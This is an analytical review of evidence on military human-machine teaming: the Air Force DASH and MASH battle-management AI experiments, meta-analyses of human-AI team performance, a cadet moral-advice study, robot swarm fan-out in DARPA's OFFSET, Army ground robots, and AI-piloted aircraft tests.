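In all these experiments, the researchers decided how often the machine would be wrong. Rebensky and colleagues told participants that the drones would be right about 90% of the time, which was roughly true in every mission. They also varied which drones made the mistakes, so that no single drone looked consistently worse. In the field, operators seldom know how accurate their drones are, and the enemy will try to reduce that accuracy. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool others running the same software, so mistakes will tend to cluster.

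The experiments also gave participants a reasonable chance of spotting mistakes. In Mercado's task, an alert pointed to the better plan. An operator in combat may have only the machine's report, or a second report that is older and less reliable. Even an operator with Operator B's good judgement needs evidence that the advice is wrong.

Participants in these experiments stood to lose only a few points or part of a small bonus. It's hard to say whether real danger would make operators check the automation more or less. Fear of killing a friendly soldier might make them check more, while pressure might leave them no time to check. Rebensky and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under a heavy workload used automation even when they did not trust it, which suggests that low trust does little to keep busy operators from relying on automation.

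The missions lasted minutes or less, and participants could give them their full attention. Barnes and colleagues point out that combat is too volatile for anyone to schedule when a supervisor will attend to each machine, and that soldiers in the field need equipment that is light, quiet, easy to use and hard for an enemy to observe. Rebensky's participants sat at a desk with two monitors and four live video feeds, so a display that helped them might be useless on a small screen in the rain.

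Barnes and colleagues found that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention affected how people worked with agents throughout the RoboLeader experiments. Armed forces select and train people for some of these abilities, so the average student may not be representative of the average operator. It therefore makes sense to test planning tools on serving battle managers as well.

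## Experiments with cadets and serving battle managers

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has been testing planning software with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during an operation. The series is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Because its participants do this work for a living, DASH is more realistic than most of the laboratory research. But the results come mainly from press releases and interviews, which leave out basic details such as how many plans the evaluators scored.

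### How the experiments work

The Air Force built DASH around its Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into 52 separate decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports that 13 of the 52 belong to battle management. Each experiment in 2025 tested software for one of them:

- **DASH 1 (April):** deciding what action, if any, to take towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it.
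- **DASH 2 (July):** choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target.
- **DASH 3 (September):** building a course of action around such a choice, including the refuelling, jamming and surveillance it needs.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the usual procedure for these experiments. Battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations. Programmers watch them, then spend two weeks writing software to help. The battle managers try the software in similar scenarios and tell the programmers what to fix. The experiments take place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas so that companies can take part easily.

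This is a good way to develop software quickly but a weak way to measure its effect. The battle managers use the tools only after practising on similar problems without them, so practice may account for some of any improvement. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the tools and half without.

### Choosing actions and weapons

In DASH 1, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), which reproduces the Air Force's press release, reports that crews using the tools made decisions seven times faster on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Practice is unlikely to explain a change that large.

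The release adds that the software's errors were "on par with human error". Unlike the speed figure, which describes people using the tools, the error figure describes the tools' own answers, so it is unclear whether the faster crews made more or fewer mistakes than before.

Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the tools responded in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and were about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to the tool's algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

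Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, recalls that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his figures, the software was about 120 times faster per set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. The tools were clearly much quicker, but none of these figures measures how long an operator needs to check their output.

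Checking the tools' solutions could take most of the time saved. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes for a single problem, longer than it took to solve one by hand. But the tools ranked their recommendations, so an operator might read only the top few. The Air Force has not published how often the highest-ranked options were valid, which would be the most useful figure.

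Claude also said that some of the plans were not viable and that the errors were subtle. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A battle manager would have considered the weather without being told, but the error may not have been entirely due to the software. The commander of the squadron that hosts DASH told DefenseScoop that some tools gave inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data.

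Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow so that operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. This safeguard would help them spot an absurd plan, but it would be less help with a plausible plan that depends on a sensor that can't see through cloud.

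### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

DASH 3 had seven programming teams, again including one from the military, and operators from the US, Canada and the UK. Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced. People typically took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

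In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike, but others involved protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Most of the participants knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers kept them under pressure.

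The problems were new to the software too, and both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them, while the best tools retained everything. So DASH 3 was largely a test of absorbing unfamiliar material quickly, which is an important skill in a war involving several services. It is much weaker evidence about how the tools would compare with an experienced crew planning a familiar kind of airstrike.

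The best tool's developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% score therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, while the time of under a minute excludes the preparation. Nobody reorganised the documents for the human planners. In a real operation, new reports would keep arriving in whatever format their senders used, so somebody would have to keep preparing the data or automate that work.

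Weather was again a gap. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers manually announced events such as airfield closures. DASH 3 therefore did little to show whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described after DASH 2.

Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. Suppose software did all 13 steps and was right 97% of the time at each. If the errors were independent and nobody caught them, only 0.97¹³, or 67%, of the finished plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or meant to replace human planners on its own.

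The scoring is also open to some doubt, because viability is partly a matter of judgement. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. A viable plan can also be unfinished, and one participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

### Picking the best of several tools

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% appears to cover all the human planners. This matters because the best score in a group is usually partly luck.

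Suppose six tools are equally good, and each produces valid plans 80% of the time. Evaluators score 30 plans from each. A tool will get 24 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.2. Some of the six will do better than 24 by chance and some worse. If *F(k)* is the probability that one tool gets *k* or fewer right, the probability that all six do so is *F(k)*⁶. The average score of the best tool is then

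*30 − [F(0)⁶ + F(1)⁶ + … + F(29)⁶] = 26.6*

That is about 89%, although every tool's true score is 80%. If the Air Force bought the winning tool and ran it on new problems, the tool's score would probably drop by about nine percentage points.

A score of 97% corresponds to 29 plans out of 30. A tool that averages 80% would score at least that high about 1% of the time, and the best of six such tools would do so about 6% of the time. So luck alone probably would not raise the top score from 80% to 97%, though it could easily add several points.

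Luck could not plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%. If all six tools were really no better than the human planners, the top score among them would average about 60%. The best tool was very likely better than the planners at the task as the organisers set it, but how much better is uncertain.

The size of the effect depends on how many plans the evaluators scored. With 300 plans from each tool instead of 30, the best of the six would average only about 83%. But a tool that gets a missile's range wrong may repeat the mistake in every plan that uses it, so 300 plans from a few scenarios might contain little more information than 30 unrelated ones.

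Buyers are still right to care about the best tool, since they can choose which one to buy. The solution is to test the winner again on fresh problems and report that score along with the average for all the tools. This would also better fit the aim of the series, which the squadron's commander told DefenseScoop was to show that the process had improved, not that one company's software was better than another's.

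### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions from 2025 in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One company's program recommended what to do about a target, another's matched weapons to that action, and a third's built the full plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote software to pass data between the three programs. US Space Force members joined the crews for the first time.

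The most specific result is one captain's estimate, reported by Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that the captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. By then the team also had an extra week of practice. The experiment's lead at the laboratory reported that the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week, after the developers responded to feedback.

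Two months later, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Neither account gives an accuracy score, which matters because errors can accumulate when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right 91% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the chain is right 51% of the time. An operator who checks the result after each tool could prevent some of these failures, but the checks would slow the process somewhat.

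The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the crew's baseline runs and its runs with the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. This is a better measuring system than the earlier accounts describe, but Henley gives no figures from it. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like real command decisions, but evaluators will find it harder to judge what percentage of answers are valid.

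### Whether anyone scored people and tools together

No published DASH or MASH result completes the three-way comparison of people alone, the tools alone and the two together.

| Experiment | People alone | Tools alone | People with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline run | Errors on a par with people's | Decisions seven times faster; no error rate |
| DASH 2 | Baseline run | Answers in under ten seconds; accuracy on a par with people's | No separate accuracy score |
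| DASH 3 | 48% viable in about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable in under a minute | No score |
| MASH | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | No score | Five or six taskings in that time; no accuracy score |
| DASH, July 2026 | Baseline runs; no figures | No score | Runs with tools; no figures |

The Air Force may have some of the missing numbers, because the Department of War's account of DASH 2 says the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools on speed, quantity and quality. But the accuracy result it reports is for the software.

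The gap is most serious in DASH 3, because the Air Force intends people to make the final decisions. An operator using a tool that scored 97% could still do worse than the tool alone, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose the tool produces 100 plans, of which 97 are valid. The operator catches half of the three bad plans but also wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and replaces every rejected plan with one of their own. On average, the operator keeps 87.3 valid plans and writes 11.2 replacements. If 48% of the replacements are valid, the total is about 93 valid plans, four fewer than the tool produced alone. If 90% are valid, as they might be on a familiar problem, the total is just over 97. Whether the operator improves on the tool's results therefore depends partly on how well they plan without it.

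### What other experiments on people and AI have found

Research outside the military supports the general point. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers.

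The meta-analysis measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

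| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This is plausible. The unfamiliar problems in DASH 3 may therefore have created the conditions in which people add least to a team, as well as affecting the comparison between people and software. Based on these averages, operators using the best DASH 3 tool would be expected to score between 48% and 97%, but on problems they knew well, they might outscore the tool working alone.

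Results also varied by type of task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) but not when they created something (*g* = 0.19, not reliably different from zero). Choosing a weapon from a list is a decision task, but writing a course of action is partly creative, so the average loss may be too pessimistic a guide to DASH 3.

There is also a statistical reason to think the loss is slightly overstated. The combination is compared with the better of two measured scores, and choosing the better score favours whichever was luckier, just as picking the best of six tools does. This sets the standard a little too high. The bias is probably small when the people's and the AI's scores are far apart, but it could matter when they are close.

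A newer meta-analysis covers generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The results were much like the earlier ones. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but, even with more capable AI, still did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

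Only 171 of the 1,955 effects include a score for the AI alone, so the Air Force's incomplete comparison is not unusual. The agents may also have misread some papers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The findings about what makes teams work are exploratory. The one most relevant to battle management is that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In DASH 3, by contrast, the software drafted a whole course of action for people to review.

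The results behind these averages vary widely, and in both meta-analyses more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Some combinations outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own, and with help from the language model GPT-4o they did better than both that score and GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, which suggests that they were doing more than copying its answers.

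Feedback may explain some of the differences. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the human or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but it was based on only 24 effects and its credible interval included zero.

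Berger and colleagues caution that none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else in the experiments could explain the difference. If feedback does explain it, battle managers might get much more from a planning tool after months of exercises in which they learn which of its plans would have failed. They could not count on learning this in combat, where feedback is often late or misleading and a rejected plan never gets tried.

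### Cadets with a human or robot adviser

Most DASH crews worked with their software for about two weeks, but the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human. Both advisers helped with the same simulated command tasks, such as gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

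At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical dilemma in a war between two countries. They had five options:

| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | Some of each | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

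The cadets first chose without advice. They then read a recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The two groups changed at almost the same rate, 20 of 41 with the robot (49%) and 10 of 21 with the human (48%). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again. The median answer went from 2 to 3 and back to 2.

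The sample is too small to support Tossell and colleagues' conclusion that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people can. The groups differed by one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 25 points in the human's favour to about 27 in the robot's, so the robot could have been much less or much more persuasive than the human.

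The comparison was also limited because both advisers gave their recommendations as written text. The cadets read the same words attributed to different sources, and one cadet in the group with the human adviser did not remember who the adviser was. A robot that argued for its recommendations aloud might have had more or less influence.

No group was asked to choose again without advice. Some people change their answer just because they are asked twice, which they may take as a hint that their first answer was wrong. If 15% of cadets would have changed without advice, the recommendation would account for about 33 of the 48 percentage points. But the cadets mostly moved toward the advice, and then back when it reversed, so indecision alone is unlikely to explain all the changes.

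The adviser's influence is harder to separate from the content of the message. The first recommendation drew attention to the total number of deaths, and a note from the researchers with the same reminder might have worked just as well. A small move in the middle of the scale was also attractive, because going from option 2 to option 3 saves a million lives, while going from 3 to 4 saves none. Some of the cadets who moved may have been responding to these numbers rather than to the adviser.

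The study also does not show that three months together made any difference, because it had no comparison group that received the same advice from an unfamiliar source. All the cadets heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the study cannot show whether cadets return to protecting civilians because of their values or because they follow the latest advice. Testing that would require another group that heard the recommendations in reverse order.

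Tossell and colleagues report that 14 of the 30 cadets who initially moved ended with a different answer from their original one, and describe this as a lasting change that combined the advice with the cadets' own beliefs. The paper's other figures suggest that these cadets were simply following the second recommendation. Across the whole sample, 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, and only one ended up less so. At least 13 of the 14 must therefore have moved past their original answer in the direction of the second recommendation, rather than keeping part of the first. The researchers recorded the final answers immediately after the second recommendation, so nobody knows whether any of the changes lasted.

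The second recommendation had less effect than the first. Only six of the 32 cadets who had resisted the first changed their answer after the second, bringing the total who had changed to 34. Some cadets seem to have been generally open to persuasion, while others had made up their minds. If the same is true of commanders, the average effect of an AI adviser could be misleading, because a single recommendation might determine one commander's decision and have no effect on another's.

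The dilemma is very unlike most tactical decisions. A platoon leader does not choose between millions of certain deaths, and usually has to consider whether the adviser's facts are right. The task also had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the advice improved or worsened anyone's judgement. But they suggest that the order in which a machine presents its recommendations could affect what people decide. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations at the same time, which seems sensible, though they did not test it.

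## Field exercises and flight tests

Unlike planning tools, which advise someone at a desk, drones and ground robots have to cross real terrain and stay in communication. Much of their appeal to armed forces depends on one person directing several of them.

### How many machines one person can direct

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after its operator stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again, including time spent thinking.

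*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. Each drone takes up 20 of every 140 seconds of the operator's time, so one operator can run 140/20 = 7 drones.

This assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator becomes free, but in practice several may need it at once. If each drone waits an average of 20 seconds for attention, and that wait counts as part of the interaction time, the fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

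The formula also assumes that the robots are alike, both times stay constant, switching between robots takes no time or effort, and the operator has no other job. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction time tends to rise as an operator takes on more robots, because there is more to remember. An operator who distrusts a robot will also step in early, which shortens neglect time even if the robot is working well. Extra robots help only if there is work and room for them. A high fan-out isn't always good, because a slower robot has a longer neglect time simply from taking longer to reach its next obstacle, yet it gets less done.

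Experimenters can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until performance stops improving, or by giving an operator more robots than anyone could use and counting how many are working at a time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then use the formula to calculate interaction effort, which is hard to observe because much of it is thought. If each drone stays active for 140 seconds per order and an operator keeps seven active, the interaction effort is 20 seconds per drone.

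Later models relax some of the assumptions. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* allows both times to vary and finds that the largest team a person can manage is never smaller than the fan-out. An operator with seven drones will sometimes have nothing to do, so an eighth adds some output even though all of them then wait longer. This probably explains the apparent contradiction with the lower figure for drones that have to wait. The order in which the operator helps the robots also matters. In simulations of an area survey, robots covered ground much faster under another rule than under first come, first served. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, including Goodrich (2025), propose a model that they report is more accurate than earlier ones.

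The assumption that interaction time stays constant failed in an underground robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which allowed each team one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet designed to need very little human involvement. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found. The designers learned that quick human intervention was sometimes useful, but the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the designers improved the interface.

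### One commander and a swarm

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, according to *GURU* (2026). For its final exercise in November 2021, two industry teams each brought a swarm to a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

If one person directed 100 robots individually and spent 20 seconds on each, the formula would require a neglect time of 33 minutes, but most of the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The teams avoided this by giving orders to groups. If a 20-second order keeps a group of 12 drones busy for two minutes, the fan-out is seven groups, or 84 drones.

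In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. Its swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander started a prepared plan, then added orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software chose suitable vehicles for each order, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The mission was to find and secure an important target. Printed tags represented people, bombs and intelligence, and a robot that came too close to a hostile tag was disabled until a simulated medic revived it.

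The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They combined these into a score out of 100 and classed 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were 60 or more. That is 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. On a day when distinguished visitors watched, the team tried to keep as many of its 91 real vehicles moving as it could. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The demonstration made the job harder because the commander started intervening earlier, when normally the commander would have let blocked vehicles sort themselves out.

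The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles to accept orders. The size of the swarm had little to do with it. One of the two commanders later described feeling "red lined" when the software's choice of vehicles was unreliable and the commander had to pick each one by hand. The formula would predict this, because picking vehicles one by one brings back the interaction time that group orders had saved.

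The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload, which was probably one of the largest parts of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The scores are better evidence of when the job got harder than of how close the commanders were to their limits.

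Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the 100 robots included simulated ones. Field shifts with one commander used at most 93 real vehicles, except in one where the team planned to use 118 but lost its network before it could launch them. The team put out 140 real vehicles only on the last day, when two commanders shared the town. One commander found this easier, but the other found it harder because they had to talk more and it was sometimes unclear whose order had caused something. The team had hoped to bring at least 250 real vehicles, but *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's whole fleet numbered 183.

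Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Soldiers with a few weeks' training might do much worse. Other people also helped the commanders by preparing the vehicles, changing batteries, watching for accidents and walking through the launch area to revive drones.

Some failures would have been serious in combat. In strong winds, one type of drone began falling out of the sky while the commander's display was not updating. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, leaving the team "flying blind," in one commander's words, but it kept sending out robots.

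The second team, from the contractor Northrop Grumman, had 174 vehicles running at once by the end of the event. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) concludes that a single operator can control more than 150. The operator entered all the orders with a laptop and mouse, but a separate commander decided what the swarm should do next. An engineer monitored the vehicles' health, another person ran field operations, a network engineer supported the team, and eight or nine more people handled logistics, deployment and safety. The team therefore had 13 or 14 people, or 12 to 13 vehicles per person. For a force that wants to save manpower, that ratio matters as well as the number of vehicles.

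The second team also reported that a swarm of 100 vehicles detected 600 of the 1,901 tags on the range in about 20 minutes. But its ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mainly took part in the first phase of the mission, reconnaissance. Neither team compared its swarm with several operators running fewer robots each, or with soldiers searching the town on foot. OFFSET therefore measured one commander's workload and one swarm's detections, but not whether using a swarm was a better way to take a town than these alternatives.

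The commander also seldom had to decide whether to believe a drone, because a correctly read printed tag identified exactly what the drone had found. That decision was central to the laboratory experiments on reliance. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that had to recognise real people and weapons would make more errors and might add to the commander's workload.

### Army robots on the ground

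The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme used more operators than robots. In a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers in the back of modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled robots converted from old armoured carriers. Each robot needed two soldiers, one to drive it and one to operate its weapon and sensors. A larger experiment at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022 used purpose-built prototypes.

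Each robot had two operators, which is worse than the fan-out formula's minimum of one robot per operator, the value for a robot with no neglect time. Soldiers steered the robots largely by remote control, so the experiments mostly tested crewed-uncrewed teaming rather than human-autonomy teaming. This arrangement could still be worthwhile because it keeps the crew away from enemy fire, but it does not save manpower. The Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one soldier run several robots, but it cancelled the programme in 2025, largely because of cost, before showing that this was possible.

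In October 2023 the Army announced human-machine integrated formations, which add robots to existing infantry and armoured units so that a machine rather than a soldier makes first contact with the enemy. Soldiers tried out such combinations at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2024. The Army does not appear to have published how many operators each robot needed there or how often people had to take over. The idea has continued under other names. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army's 2026 budget included an "Autonomy Formation" effort to speed up robotics for infantry and armoured units.

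The most recent large ground tests covered breaching, which means opening a path through mines, wire and other obstacles, often under fire. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) is the Army's account of two weeks of trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. Soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent self-driving trucks to clear the obstacles. Drones flew from a container, other equipment searched for mines, and a turret on a pickup truck protected the group from enemy drones.

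Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) adds an eyewitness report. The turret, which fires a shotgun, destroyed two flying targets, and an explosive line charge was detonated after a truck moved it into place. A separate crew used software to help find hidden mines in aerial images. Allums describes the turret's weapon as "human-authorized", so the machine could track a drone but a person had to approve the shot.

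These reports are good evidence that the equipment worked at least once, on a range, with its developers present. They give much too little information to support the Army's claim that the trials validated a human-machine teaming concept. Allums does not report how many people each truck needed, how often someone had to take over, how many attempts failed, or how long a crewed breach of the same obstacles would have taken. Because soldiers and developers worked side by side, it is also hard to know whether the soldiers could have managed without the developers.

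The soldiers' role seems to have grown. Defense Daily reports that the project began in late 2022, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the July 2024 round as field demonstrations by engineering companies. By 2026 soldiers were planning the routes and dispatching the trucks. Defense Daily also reported plans for further assessments, followed by an autumn exercise at the National Training Center. That exercise would be a harder test because units there have to coordinate breaching with the rest of an attack.

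A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division had already tried a robotic breach during a training-centre rotation. *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026) reports that the brigade's own commander considered it successful. The rotation was probably more realistic than a test range, but a commander is not an independent judge of the brigade's performance. In *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks, breach razor wire*, Seck (2026) reports one officer's estimate that a brigade in sustained combat would need 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week. At that rate, operators would have little chance to get to know any one drone, so any familiarity of the kind Wood wants handlers to develop would have to be with the software.

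The Army has also started testing robots with more discretion over targets. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report a test at Fort Knox of robots that can find targets and coordinate attacks. The Army could judge a truck following a route largely by its takeovers per mile, but for a robot that looks for people to attack, it would also need to know how often operators approved wrong targets and rejected right ones.

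The Army is reorganising before this kind of evidence is available. Oliverio reports that in July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes for autonomous breaching, with an assessment planned for early 2027. In October it ordered a new command for autonomous systems, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include breaching, reconnaissance and crewed-uncrewed teaming. Oliverio also cites two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who argue that autonomy becomes important only when a brigade has enough machines to change how it fights as a whole. If they are right, tests of a few trucks on one lane will be a poor guide to the eventual benefit. Such tests may also understate the difficulty, since OFFSET encountered congestion and overloaded networks that a handful of robots would not have caused.

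### AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, software trained by machine learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights included close-range mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

DARPA announced that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. This is one of the few takeover figures these programmes have published, and it is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence the more dogfights there were. If there were 20 without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the 21 flights, so later flights were not repetitions of the earlier ones.

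DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights. The unpublished scores could have supplied the first two parts of a comparison between a person alone, a machine alone and a team. The dogfights also did not test a team in the usual sense, because the safety pilots were there to prevent an accident, not to help win.

The programme studied trust separately, at the University of Iowa, using a small L-29 jet trainer. The pilot being tested sat in the back and worked on a battle-management task. In early flights, a safety pilot in front followed steering cues from the software, so the AI seemed to the test subject to be flying. Instruments in the cockpit recorded the subject's physical responses and gaze. A pilot who kept looking up to check on the aircraft presumably trusted it less than one who concentrated on the task.

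This measures behaviour rather than reported trust. It resembles a method Olsen and Goodrich recommend, in which the operator gets a second task and researchers measure how much of it they complete. But to measure calibration, researchers would have to vary the quality of the flying and see whether pilots checked more when it got worse. They would also have to allow for pilots who look up out of habit or because they feel sick.

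The main practical use for such software is in uncrewed wingmen, which the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft. They would fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors or weapons. The Air Force cleared the first of them for production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*) and awarded contracts for the mission software at the same time (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). As of September, the plan was for at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

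The latest milestone was a missile launch by General Atomics' YFQ-42A over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that it was the first collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) to fire an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, also covers the test. The target was digital, not physical. The launch is an engineering achievement and shows that the aircraft can release a missile from an internal bay, but it provides no evidence about how well a pilot and a wingman fight together.

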